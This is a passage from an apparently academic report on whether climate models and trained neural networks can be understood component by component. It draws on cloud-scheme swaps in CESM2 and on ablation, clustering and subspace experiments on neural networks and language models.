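To find the cause, Jiang Zhu and colleagues put older cloud schemes back into the model one at a time, as they report in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (2022). This follows the "first law of climate modeling" that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed in 1979, which is to make no more than one change at a time in order to understand cause and effect. One scheme governs how ice crystals first form (ice nucleation), one governs how droplets and crystals grow and fall (microphysics), and one governs the turbulence that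 produces low clouds. To save computing time, the team used a coarser grid, on which the unmodified model cooled by 9.0°C in 100 simulated years.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Warming from doubled CO₂ (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Old ice nucleation | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Old microphysics | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Old turbulence | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Old atmosphere model | 6.3 | 3.7 |
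| Limit on ice crystals removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Shorter time steps in microphysics | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Limit removed and shorter steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Restoring either the old microphysics or the old ice nucleation brought the cooling back into the plausible range. Restoring the old turbulence scheme made almost no difference. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe the original fault as an instability, though Zhu and colleagues report excessive cooling.

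The new schemes represented cloud physics better than the old ones, so the team wanted to keep them. They examined the microphysics and found a limit on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Developers had added the limit to restrain an older nucleation scheme that ran with half-hour time steps, and they did not update it when they replaced that scheme. The new scheme could therefore add ice to a cloud but not add crystals, so the crystals grew too large and fell out too fast. The team suspects that the resulting shortage of ice made the clouds less able to dampen temperature changes.

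The error came from a mismatch between the new nucleation scheme and a leftover piece of code, so restoring the old scheme removed it even though the new scheme was not itself wrong. Swapping components showed the team where they could remove the error, but they had to read the code to find its cause.

Removing the limit gave some clouds about ten times as many ice crystals as observations suggest. Shortening the time step in the microphysics from 600 to 75 seconds largely corrected this and reduced the model's sensitivity further. The final version also needed slight retuning and a new, simpler limit on ice crystals. It predicts about 4°C of warming from doubled carbon dioxide and matches observed cloud cover better than CESM2 does, but its pattern of sunlight reflected by clouds is slightly less accurate.

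We can also use these results to check whether the components' effects add up. Restoring the old ice nucleation, microphysics and turbulence one at a time reduces the ice-age cooling by 3.1, 2.7 and 0.1°C, a total of 5.9°C, but restoring the whole old atmosphere model reduces it by only 2.7°C. The old atmosphere differs in a few other schemes too, which may explain part of the gap. The climate in the ice-age runs was also still changing after 100 years, but the runs with doubled carbon dioxide had settled and show the same pattern. Their separate reductions total 4.0°C, compared with 2.4°C for the whole old atmosphere. Two of the changes each remove much of the same effect, as in the two-branch formula with c = 4.

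The effects of the two repairs, by contrast, are nearly additive. Removing the limit alone reduces the warming from doubled carbon dioxide by 1.1°C, and shortening the time steps alone reduces it by 1.3°C, for a sum of 2.4°C. Making both changes reduces it by 2.1°C. How close the same model is to modular can therefore vary greatly between pairs of changes.

### Fuzzy modularity

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that tracing a climate model's successes and failures to its parts is extremely difficult or even impossible. In their view, such a model has only fuzzy modularity. Its parts are distinct, but its behaviour comes from their interactions as the model runs, so we cannot reproduce it by running each part separately and combining the results. If a model responds differently to aerosols after a modeller installs a new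 cloud scheme, the reason may be how the scheme interacts with the chemistry, with the vegetation or with several other parts at once.

The way modellers work also makes the parts depend on one another. They test a new parameterization inside the current model, so they end up with one that suits the parts already there. Some of those parts are what programmers call kludges, inelegant fixes that work but that people may not fully understand. A kludge is hard to remove once later code depends on it. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that modellers lack "analytic understanding", the ability to identify how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures.

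Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, extends the argument to complex simulations in general. He argues that building them unavoidably involves some parameterization, tuning and kludging, which erode modularity. This makes it hard to validate a simulation part by part. In a 2016 draft, Lenhard wrote that modularity "degenerates", but in the published abstract he wrote only that it "tends to degenerate", which leaves room for exceptions.

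Tuning can cause the erosion. If modellers choose the humidity threshold h₀ to make the whole model fit observations, its value may partly compensate for errors elsewhere. Once someone corrects those errors, the threshold no longer fits. Zhu and colleagues met a similar problem when they used the old turbulence scheme in their carbon dioxide experiment. They raised the threshold for low clouds from 0.95 to 0.99 because the model would otherwise have drifted into a cold climate. The 6.2°C in the table therefore reflects both the old scheme and the higher threshold.

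O'Loughlin argues that Lenhard and Winsberg's claim that modellers can't track down errors is hard to reconcile with cases where, as they admit, modellers did. O'Loughlin also points out that their evidence comes from projects that compared many models, where organisers postponed or dropped the goal of explaining the differences. The 31 AMIP models differed in many ways at once, and no one person knew how all the groups had built and tuned theirs. Diagnosis would therefore have been difficult even if every group had understood its own model perfectly. AMIP still led to 26 diagnostic subprojects, several of which identified sources of error.

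O'Loughlin also objects that Lenhard and Winsberg never make clear what would count as analytic understanding. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran their model nearly 300 times to find out why it became too warm when they gave it new emissions data. They concluded that the main cause was the part of the model that produces clouds. A sceptic could still ask whether that part caused 50 or 100 per cent of the excess warmth. O'Loughlin thinks that if sceptics can reject every diagnosis this way, no evidence from modelling practice could ever count against them.

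The ice-age results suggest that the sceptic's question is reasonable but often has no answer. Either of two swaps removes most or all of the excess cooling, so nobody can say what percentage each scheme caused without adopting a convention such as the Shapley value. If analytic understanding means knowing each part's share, Lenhard and Winsberg are right that it is often unattainable. But Zhu and colleagues found the outdated limit and removed it without knowing the shares. They did so even though the limit was much like the kludges that Lenhard and Winsberg describe and had distorted a newer component, as those two would expect. *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference abstract, asks whether holism undermines attempts to repair overly sensitive models piece by piece. In this case, holism made the repair harder but did not prevent it.

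O'Loughlin and colleagues also point to longer-term progress. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not say whether changes in clouds would strengthen or weaken global warming. By 2021, it had high confidence that they would strengthen it. The authors partly credit better schemes for low clouds, which included, for instance, the turbulence that arises when cloud tops lose heat. This is weaker evidence than a swap, since much else in the models changed over those twenty years.

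*Moving beyond post-hoc XAI* accepts fuzzy modularity as a limit on what modellers can understand. The preprint's abstract states that a model's successes and failures "can be attributed" to specific components, but the published version says they "can sometimes be attributed".

### From cloud schemes to network layers

O'Loughlin and colleagues define a component of a neural network as a functional unit of the architecture, "such as a layer or layers". Two of their three examples of component-level understanding are a network with layers that enforce conservation laws and an image generator in which researchers switched off the neurons responsible for objects such as trees.

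The third is closest to the climate cases. Pathak and colleagues built a weather network that became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. The group suspected the Fourier transform, which the network uses to break each weather map into regular waves. The transform treats the map as a flat rectangle whose opposite edges join up. This is wrong for a globe and causes problems at the poles. Bonev and colleagues replaced it with a version using waves suited to a sphere, and the new network remained stable for up to a year.

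The diagnosis succeeded, and input-output methods probably would not have led to it. But the group understood the transform because people had chosen it and its mathematics was known, which isn't true of the weights the network learned from data. The test also isolated the change less well than a swap in a climate model does. When Zhu's team restored an old cloud scheme, the rest of the code stayed the same. A network with a new transform has to be retrained, and all its weights may change, which in Schneider's terms is many changes at once.

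Julie Jebeile, one of the paper's referees, asked whether it assumes an isomorphism, a one-to-one structural match, between the layers of a network and the components of a climate model. *Reviewer comments and our responses* replies that the paper does not need one, and describes components as "just what scientists can isolate, turn on and off, in the model". These may be layers, neurons, or small networks that together make up a larger one. A neural additive model, for example, adds up the outputs of separate networks that each receive a single input.

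This answers the question as Jebeile put it, but it makes the analogy much weaker. On this definition every network has components, since we can switch off any neuron. The climate diagnoses were informative because each component had a known function and modellers had a sensible replacement for it. Gleckler's team had observations of cloud effects, and Zhu's team had an older scheme for the same task. For a layer in the middle of a trained network, there is usually no observed counterpart and no earlier version. Even the same layer from another training run will not usually fit, because its neurons may have different roles. Researchers therefore have to use reference values such as zero or the average.

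Another referee, Imme Ebert-Uphoff, doubted that this approach would suit neural networks. She argued that climate models are modular mainly because people can only build something so complex one module at a time. Training a network imposes no such constraint, so making one modular takes considerable effort and may not always be possible. The authors replied that modularity has practical benefits whatever its origin, and they left it to climate researchers to decide whether the effort is worthwhile. She also asked whether component-level understanding requires knowing one component or all of them. They answered that it comes in degrees and increases as more components are known.

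The conference abstract *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* (O'Loughlin, 2026) still relies on the conservation layers and the Fourier transform as its examples from networks. Its main addition is the argument that scientists who understand a model's components can answer more questions about what would have happened if the model had been different, and so can better explain to decision-makers when to trust it. O'Loughlin concedes that such explanations will inevitably be incomplete, particularly where components interact nonlinearly. He also proposes comparison projects designed to diagnose individual components. These would avoid the main weakness he sees in AMIP if the participating networks differed in only one component at a time.

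## Experiments that remove layers, neurons and subnetworks

Bonev and colleagues had to retrain the whole weather network to test their new transform. Researchers can avoid retraining by removing a part after training and leaving the rest unchanged. People call both procedures "ablation studies". *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out that machine-learning papers often use the term for experiments that justify a design choice by showing that a new module improves performance. Neuroscientists use ablation to learn how an existing system works, and several groups have applied it to trained networks for the same purpose.

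### Skipping a layer

Deleting the second layer from a plain stack of three, f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), feeds the output of f₁ to the third layer, which was trained only on the output of f₂. The two outputs may differ in scale, and the number in a given position may represent something different in each, so the third layer's weights no longer suit its input.

A residual network has a different design, in which each block adds its result to its input:

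output = input + F(input)

If someone removes F, the block passes its input on unchanged. The next block then receives something close to what it received in training, provided that F changed the input only slightly.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared plain and residual networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any one layer from a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. They then deleted each of the 54 blocks of a residual network in turn. Only deleting the blocks that reduce the image's resolution made a noticeable difference, and it was modest. With ten blocks deleted, the error rate was only about 20 per cent, although the network had not been trained with blocks missing.

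To explain this, the three researchers wrote out the whole calculation. For two blocks it is

output = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

Information can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of these paths, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network removes its only path. Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another, and that the network behaves much like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. However, the second block's function, F₂, acts on the sum of the first block's input and output, x + F₁(x), so we cannot divide the output of F₂ into one share per path unless F₂ is linear.

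### Two blocks that anyone can skip

Let F₁(x) = x and F₂(h) = h², and let the input be 1. The first block gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the second gives 2 + 2² = 6.

| Blocks in place | Calculation | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Second only | 1, then 1 + 1 | 2 | 4 |
| First only | 1 + 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The two single drops sum to 8, but removing both blocks lowers the output by only 5. The second block adds 4 when the first is in place and 1 when it isn't. The difference of 3 is the interaction, which the sum of the single drops counts twice. We can skip either block and still get an answer, but neither block makes an independent contribution. (Removing a term from an additive model has no such side effect.)

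The interaction also occurs without the square. With F₂(h) = h, the intact output is 4, removing either block alone lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3. The interaction arises because the second block works on what the first one produced. It disappears only if the change F₁ makes has no effect on F₂, which can happen in a real network if F₁ changes some of a layer's numbers and F₂ uses others.

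Deep residual networks may tolerate deletions simply because each block changes its input only slightly. If each of our two blocks added only 1 per cent of its input, removing either one alone would lower the output by about 0.01, and the interaction would be 0.0001. An interaction that small would be easy to miss, even though the blocks would be connected exactly as before. A network with 54 blocks has 1,431 pairs, so small interactions could still matter once many blocks are missing.

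### Removing single neurons

Researchers often look for modules by looking for neurons with an obvious speciality. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a team at DeepMind tested whether such neurons matter more than others. They measured how strongly each neuron favours one class of image:

selectivity = (average for its favourite class − average for the rest) / (sum of the two)

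A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8 for selectivity. The researchers then set neurons to zero one at a time and recorded the damage. In a small network trained to read handwritten digits, selectivity and damage barely correlated (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. A neuron that responds only to cats is therefore not necessarily needed for recognising cats.

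The same team trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they removed neurons, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Heavy dependence on particular neurons can therefore be a sign of memorisation.

Removing a neuron can have little effect on a network's overall accuracy but a large effect on its accuracy for one class. A reply to the DeepMind study found this, and *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites that reply. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, give examples from a digit-reading network with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6 per cent.

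| Neuron removed | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly some forms of 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Neuron 19 appears to recognise the digit 1 in this trained network, but that role can't be assumed to hold in others. When the group trained 20 networks from different random starting weights, recognition of a digit that depended on a few neurons in one network was often spread more evenly across neurons in another. Removing individual neurons would also miss information that lies in a subspace shared by many neurons.

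Meyes and colleagues also removed neurons in pairs and found that the joint damage was greater than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, the reverse of the two-block example. In one pair, each neuron compensated for the loss of the other. The network still recognised more than half of all 6s when either was removed alone, but misclassified them when both were removed.

In a larger image classifier, VGG-19, they removed a quarter of the filters (neurons that repeat across the image) from each of the two most important layers. One further pass through the training data restored most of the lost accuracy. Even after they removed about 80 per cent of a layer's filters, retraining brought the network to within 4 points of its original score. The remaining weights could evidently learn to do what the missing filters had been doing. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*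 (2026) notes that studies of layer removal in image models usually include retraining, so their scores reflect what a network can relearn more than what it was using.

### Trees, windows and doors

With an image generator, we can see what removing units does to the pictures. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied networks that turn random numbers into pictures of churches, bedrooms and other scenes. They first looked for units (filters that repeat across the image) whose activity coincided with an object such as a tree. Because a unit can be active where trees appear without causing them, they then searched for the sets of units that most affected whether the object appeared when forced on or off.

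Bau and colleagues set 20 of the 512 units in one layer of an image-generating network to zero. Depending on which 20 they chose, this removed most of the people, the curtains or the windows from pictures of conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is easy to remove if the network has learned to make that kind of scene both with and without it.

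They also found 20 units that caused visible flaws. Switching these units off reduced a standard measure of the statistical difference between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. This is a successful diagnosis and repair of the kind climate modellers make, and the comparison with random units makes it convincing.

Removing units has selective effects, but the units do not work independently. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), removing the tree units from church scenes left the buildings unchanged, and the later layers filled the places where trees had stood with plausible walls and windows. In the original study, forcing the door units on at a point on a building produced a door whose size and style matched the building. The same intervention in the sky or on a tree produced no door,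 so the effect of the door units depends on what the other units are doing.

Bau and colleagues mention that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows. But the network learned only from photographs, so the difficulty of removing windows from its bedroom images is at most evidence that photographed bedrooms usually have them. We would have to read the building codes to find out why they do.

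### One function stored twice

A researcher can also remove individual weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network, froze its weights and attached an on-off switch to each one. They trained only the switches on one part of the task, with a penalty for every weight left on. The weights that stayed on form a subnetwork that can do that part on its own. They then inverted the switches, which removed this subnetwork and kept everything else.

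One experiment tested whether a network that needs the same function twice stores it only once. The network received four two-digit numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. A programmer would write one addition routine and use it for both sums. The network processes its input in a single pass, so the researchers presented one pair of numbers at a time to make this reuse possible.

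| Weights kept | a + b correct (%) | c + d correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Only those selected for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| All except those selected for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| Only those selected for c + d | 1 | 100 |
| All except those selected for c + d | 92 | 21 |

Guessing gives 1 per cent. The network had learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights. The separation was even cleaner in a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps and so could have done one sum after the other.

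The inverted switches matter because the switches are trained, and training could in principle assemble a subnetwork that can add but that the intact network doesn't use. Removing such a subnetwork would probably not have ruined the sum.

This is a clear double dissociation between two copies of one function, which differ in where the numbers enter and leave the network. A neuropsychologist who saw the same pattern in patients might well infer two different abilities. In a second experiment, a network had to add or multiply, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Separate copies also lack the evidential connection that Votsis asks of a unified theory, since correct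 answers for a + b give little reason to trust the weights that compute c + d.

### How the reference value changes the verdict

Skipping a residual block is the same as replacing the output of F with zero. The result of the experiment can depend heavily on this choice of value, as in the two-block network. Suppose the network's inputs are equally often 0, 1 and 2, so that the average output of F₁ is 1.

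| Input | Intact output | F₁ set to zero | F₁ set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 12 |

For an input of 1, F₁ accounts for two-thirds of the output under the zero test and none of it under the average test. For an input of 0, only the average test of these two changes the output. Resampling replaces F₁'s output for an input of 1 with its output for 0, 1 or 2, and the network then returns 2, 6 or 12. The mean of these is about 6.7, higher than the intact output of 6, because squaring magnifies large values more than small ones.

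Replacing F₁'s output with zero measures how the network behaves without any contribution from F₁. Replacing it with its average measures only what F₁ contributes beyond that average, so it misses anything that F₁ contributes equally to every input. Resampling also measures how the network responds to information from the wrong input.

In real networks, the choice of replacement value affects which components seem important, as well as how important they seem. Li and Janson compared several replacement values with a more careful one that is available only for certain tasks. For each sentence in their name-completion task, they replaced a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information and keeps most of the rest. The ranking of components by this method had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from replacing activations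 with zero, about 0.83 with the rankings from using the average and from resampling, and 0.91 with the ranking from using the least harmful constant.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) looked for the smallest part of a language model that could still perform a given task. More of the model had to be kept when the discarded components were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages. Zeros cause more spoofing, so the task appears to need a larger subnetwork than it does.

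### Compensation

The rest of the network may also respond to a removal. *The Hydra Effect* examines a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completes 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a given athlete plays. The paper measures the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word while the rest of the network stays as it was. The total effect is the change in that score from ablating the layer and letting later layers react.

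In most layers, the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they may need. For example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention part of layer 20. In the middle of the network, such reactions restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. They occurred even though the network was trained without dropout, a method developers sometimes use to make a network robust by switching off random neurons during training.

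Sometimes a network appears to compensate for a removed component even though no other component has taken over its work. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an early component adds x to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

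The rescaling built into these models is another mechanism. Suppose one component writes a 3 into the first of two positions and another writes a 4 into the second, and the model then divides both numbers by their root mean square. The 4 becomes 1.13. If we remove the first component, the root mean square falls and the same 4 becomes 1.41. The second component's rescaled contribution is now 25 per cent larger, although its output hasn't changed.

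A small total effect can mean that a component is unimportant, that another part takes over its role, that another part normally opposes it, or that rescaling has masked the loss. The final output alone can't distinguish these cases, so *The Hydra Effect* recommends also recording how the later layers change.

### Layer removal in current language models

Today's language models are transformers, which have residual connections throughout. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated Veit's deletions on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in a range of models, which kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy. A natural interpretation of these results is that most layers are nearly redundant.

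To test how layers depend on one another, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn on mathematics problems and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though the prediction of the current word still depended on the skipped layer. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another. But the experiment removed only one layer at a time, so it could not test whether the combined effect of several layers on the prediction equals the sum of their separate effects.

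In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided four language models into groups of two layers and tested the removal of every combination of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model. Including some single-layer tests, they evaluated about 53,000 combinations. For each number of removed groups, they compared the actual increase in prediction error with the sum of the increases from removing each group alone. The table gives the average difference between the two as a percentage of the average actual increase.

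| Model | Gap with two groups removed | Gap with the most groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (six groups) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 31% (six groups) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 25% (six groups) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (four groups) |

The gap arises in two ways. Each model has a few critical groups, mostly near the start, and removing any one of them more than doubles the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Removing two critical groups does less damage than the sum of their separate effects, because losing one is enough to make the model fail. Removing two other groups that are close together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction fades with distance and is close to zero beyond about ten layers.

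Su and colleagues found that the interaction remained when they replaced the missing groups with their average contributions, so it was not just an effect of setting those contributions to zero. Compensation by later layers did not explain it either, since the interaction was only weakly related to how much of the loss those layers restored.

This pattern partly matches Simon's description of a nearly decomposable system, since distant layers hardly interact. But in Simon's description the strong interactions fall into blocks, like the rooms in his example of a building divided by walls. If the interaction between layers depends mainly on distance, every layer interacts with its own neighbours, and there is no obvious place to draw a boundary between modules.

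The same study shows that which layers a model needs least depends on what replaces them. When the team deleted four or more groups without replacing them, spreading the deletions over two or three places always did the least harm. Deleting the best single unbroken block gave a perplexity 18 to 588 per cent higher. When the team instead fitted a linear function to replace each run of missing layers, removing one block, or one block and a second run, did the least harm. The linear function replaces the combined effect of neighbouring layers, including much of their interaction.

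The conclusion also depends on the test used. The next table compares two ways of removing eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, both with linear replacements. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity (lower is better) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 13.7 | 68.4% |
| Without eight layers chosen to preserve text prediction | 22.6 | 27.0% |
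| Without a block of eight late layers | 39.4 | 67.1% |

The first choice removes middle layers that exam performance depends on. The second leaves the exam score almost intact but harms text prediction more. This is close to a double dissociation, though both removals harm text prediction. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) similarly suggests that removing late layers better preserves performance on specific tasks, while removing middle layers better preserves general language modelling.

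Whether two layers are interchangeable depends on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared copying one layer's weights over another's with exchanging the two layers, and then used each test to choose layers for deletion. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers chosen by the exchange test did several times less damage than deleting those chosen by the copying test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did equally well. A successful substitution doesn't mean that a part can be removed. In the two-block network, with an input of 1, replacing F₁ with a copy of F₂ still gives 6, but removing F₁ gives 2.

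These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since removing a single layer from a transformer still usually reduces its performance only slightly. But one can't add up those small reductions to predict the effect of removing several layers, or assume that the layers are unimportant for every task.

### What a removal can and cannot establish

If removing a component impairs performance on one task and removing random components of the same size does not, the trained network uses that component for the task. This result does not show what the component computes. A language model fails at almost everything without its first layers, but it would also fail without any part that provides input to all the others, whatever that part computes.

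Removing parts of a trained network does not show whether the network had to be organised as it was. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that removing selective neurons can show whether a trained network relies on them, but not whether it needed to learn them to perform well. Researchers have to intervene during training to find that out.

For a scientist studying the target system, the most useful example is the network that learned addition twice. Suppose a weather network similarly learned convection twice, once for each hemisphere. Removing one copy would spoil forecasts of northern storms but not southern ones, and removing the other would do the reverse. The experiment would correctly identify two separate parts of the network, but it would not be evidence that convection works differently north and south of the equator.

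## Modules that do not coincide with single neurons or layers

Layers and neurons are convenient components to remove because a network's code already defines them separately. But the network's functions may not divide by neuron or layer, and then removing a neuron damages several functions at once. Some researchers therefore first look for a division that matches the functions, either in the network's connections or in its activity.

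### Dividing the wiring diagram

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Amer and Maul describe how brain researchers treat neurons as nodes and connections as edges, usually ignoring the direction of the connections for simplicity. A good division puts most edges inside the groups and few between them. The physicist Mark Newman's modularity measure scores a division as

Q = (share of edges inside groups) − (share expected if the edges were random)

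where the random edges leave each node with the same number of connections. Without the second term, putting every node in one big group would always win.

The small hand-written network from the start of this report has six edges. If x, y and h₁ form one group and z, h₂ and the output form the other, four of the six edges fall inside a group. Half would be expected to do so if the edges were random, so Q is 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17. In the trained version, every input connects to both middle neurons, and no division has a Q above 0. All the structure is in the strength of the connections, so the graph needs weighted edges. A simple choice for each edge's weight is the absolute value of the corresponding network weight.

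Spectral clustering is a standard way to divide such a graph. It gives each node a score proportional to the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, so strongly connected nodes get similar scores. Giving every node the same score would satisfy this trivially, so the method takes the next-best solution, which has both positive and negative scores, and splits the nodes by sign. The first column of numbers below gives the scores for the trained network, scaled so that the largest is 1.

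| Node | Trained network | Same network with h₁ rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| h₁ | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| x | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Output | 0.00 | −0.92 |
| h₂ | −0.38 | −0.82 |
| y | −0.76 | −1.00 |

The method pairs h₁ with z and h₂ with y, and places x and the output almost exactly midway between the two pairs. This is sensible, since h₁ and h₂ both use x and both feed the output.

A partitioning method of this kind always returns the requested number of groups, and Amer and Maul warn that the groups may not reflect any real structure in the graph. Researchers therefore need a baseline, and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses random networks. It defines clusterability as how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside and weak connections outside. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than randomly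 initialized ones. But training also changes the sizes of the weights, and a few very large weights could make any network easier to divide. The paper therefore also compares trained networks with random networks that have the same distribution of weights. Trained networks were often more clusterable than these too, which suggests that training arranges the weights into groups as well as changing their sizes. Filan and colleagues also found ways to encourage clustering during training.

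Neither comparison shows that a cluster has a function of its own. The small trained network has clear clusters, but the double dissociation between h₁ and h₂ appeared only when the reference values were averages, not zeros. The wiring is the same in both experiments, so we can't use it to predict the result.

The clusters can also change when the function doesn't. Suppose we multiply all the weights coming into h₁, and its bias, by 10, and divide the weight going out of it by 10. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, so h₁ becomes ten times larger, the smaller outgoing weight cancels this, and the network produces the same output for every input. But the last column of the table shows that x is now grouped with h₁ and z, and the output with h₂ and y. Training may well favour one scaling over another, so clusters in real networks need not be this arbitrary. Still, showing that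 a cluster is a functional part requires running the network and seeing what the cluster does.

### Three ways for functions to share a layer

Researchers who instead start from the neurons' activity often find mixed selectivity, meaning that individual neurons respond to combinations of things and have no clear speciality. Saha, Bergen and Khosla think such networks may still be modular at the level of subspaces.

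To test this, Saha and colleagues take the list of activations in a layer, h, and transform it with a matrix Q:

z = Qh

They then split the new list z into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a residual block for everything else. The three levels of modularity differ in what Q may do. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and they carry two quantities, a and b.

| Level | Permitted Q | Example of activity it can separate |
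|---|---|---|
| Unit | Permutation: only reorders the neurons | (a, b) |
| Orthogonal | Rotation: preserves all lengths and angles (QᵀQ = I) | (0.8a − 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b) |
| Linear | Any invertible matrix with a limited condition number | (a + b, b) |

Each level includes the ones above it. In the third example, a acts on the first neuron alone and b acts on both equally, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. No rotation can line them up with separate axes, because rotation preserves angles and the axes are perpendicular. But we can recover a by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's, which is a linear operation.

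The choice of coordinates matters when we remove a component. If a = 2 and b = 3, the neurons have values (5, 3). Setting the first neuron to zero gives (0, 3), and a later layer that subtracts the second value from the first would compute a as −3. If we instead transform to z, set a to zero there and transform back, the neurons have values (3, 3), so a is 0 and b is still 3.

The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that Q stretches any direction. In this example it is 2.6. If b barely affected the second neuron, so that the activity was (a + b, 0.01b), we could still separate a and b, but the condition number would be 200 and any error in the second neuron would grow a hundredfold when we recovered them. Without a limit on the condition number, we could count two functions as separable even if they used almost the same direction.

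Mixed selectivity and superposition are both compatible with all of this except unit-level modularity. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Saha and colleagues point out that superposition concerns how features share space, whereas modularity in their sense concerns whether we can disrupt one computation and spare another. A network could therefore have superposition without modularity, or modularity without superposition.

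### Measuring a double dissociation

Saha and colleagues find Q by training it. They attach a simple linear readout to each of the first two blocks and adjust Q until block A is enough to do task A and block B is enough to do task B. Then they run the original network on new trials, setting one block to zero at every time step, and measure how far accuracy falls on each task. They combine the four drops into an index:

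index = (smaller of the two intended drops) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

An intended drop is the damage to task A from removing block A, or to task B from removing block B. The score is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended drop, or 0 if that difference is negative. A high score therefore requires that each removal damage its own task and do little harm to the other.

One of their experiments uses recurrent networks that see moving coloured dots, in simplified numerical form, and have to report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a cue. These are the average accuracies of ten networks with a linear Q:

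| Removed | Motion correct (%) | Colour correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The index is meant to approach 1 for a perfect dissociation, but it can't do so here because each question has two possible answers, and a network that has lost all the motion information still gets half of them right by guessing. Accuracy could fall by only about 37 points before reaching chance, which limits the index to about 0.37, and 0.28 is three-quarters of that. Index values from tasks with different odds of guessing right are therefore not directly comparable.

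In these networks, the separation appeared only at the linear level. Neither sorting the neurons nor rotating the activity gave an index much above zero for any subspace size the team tried.

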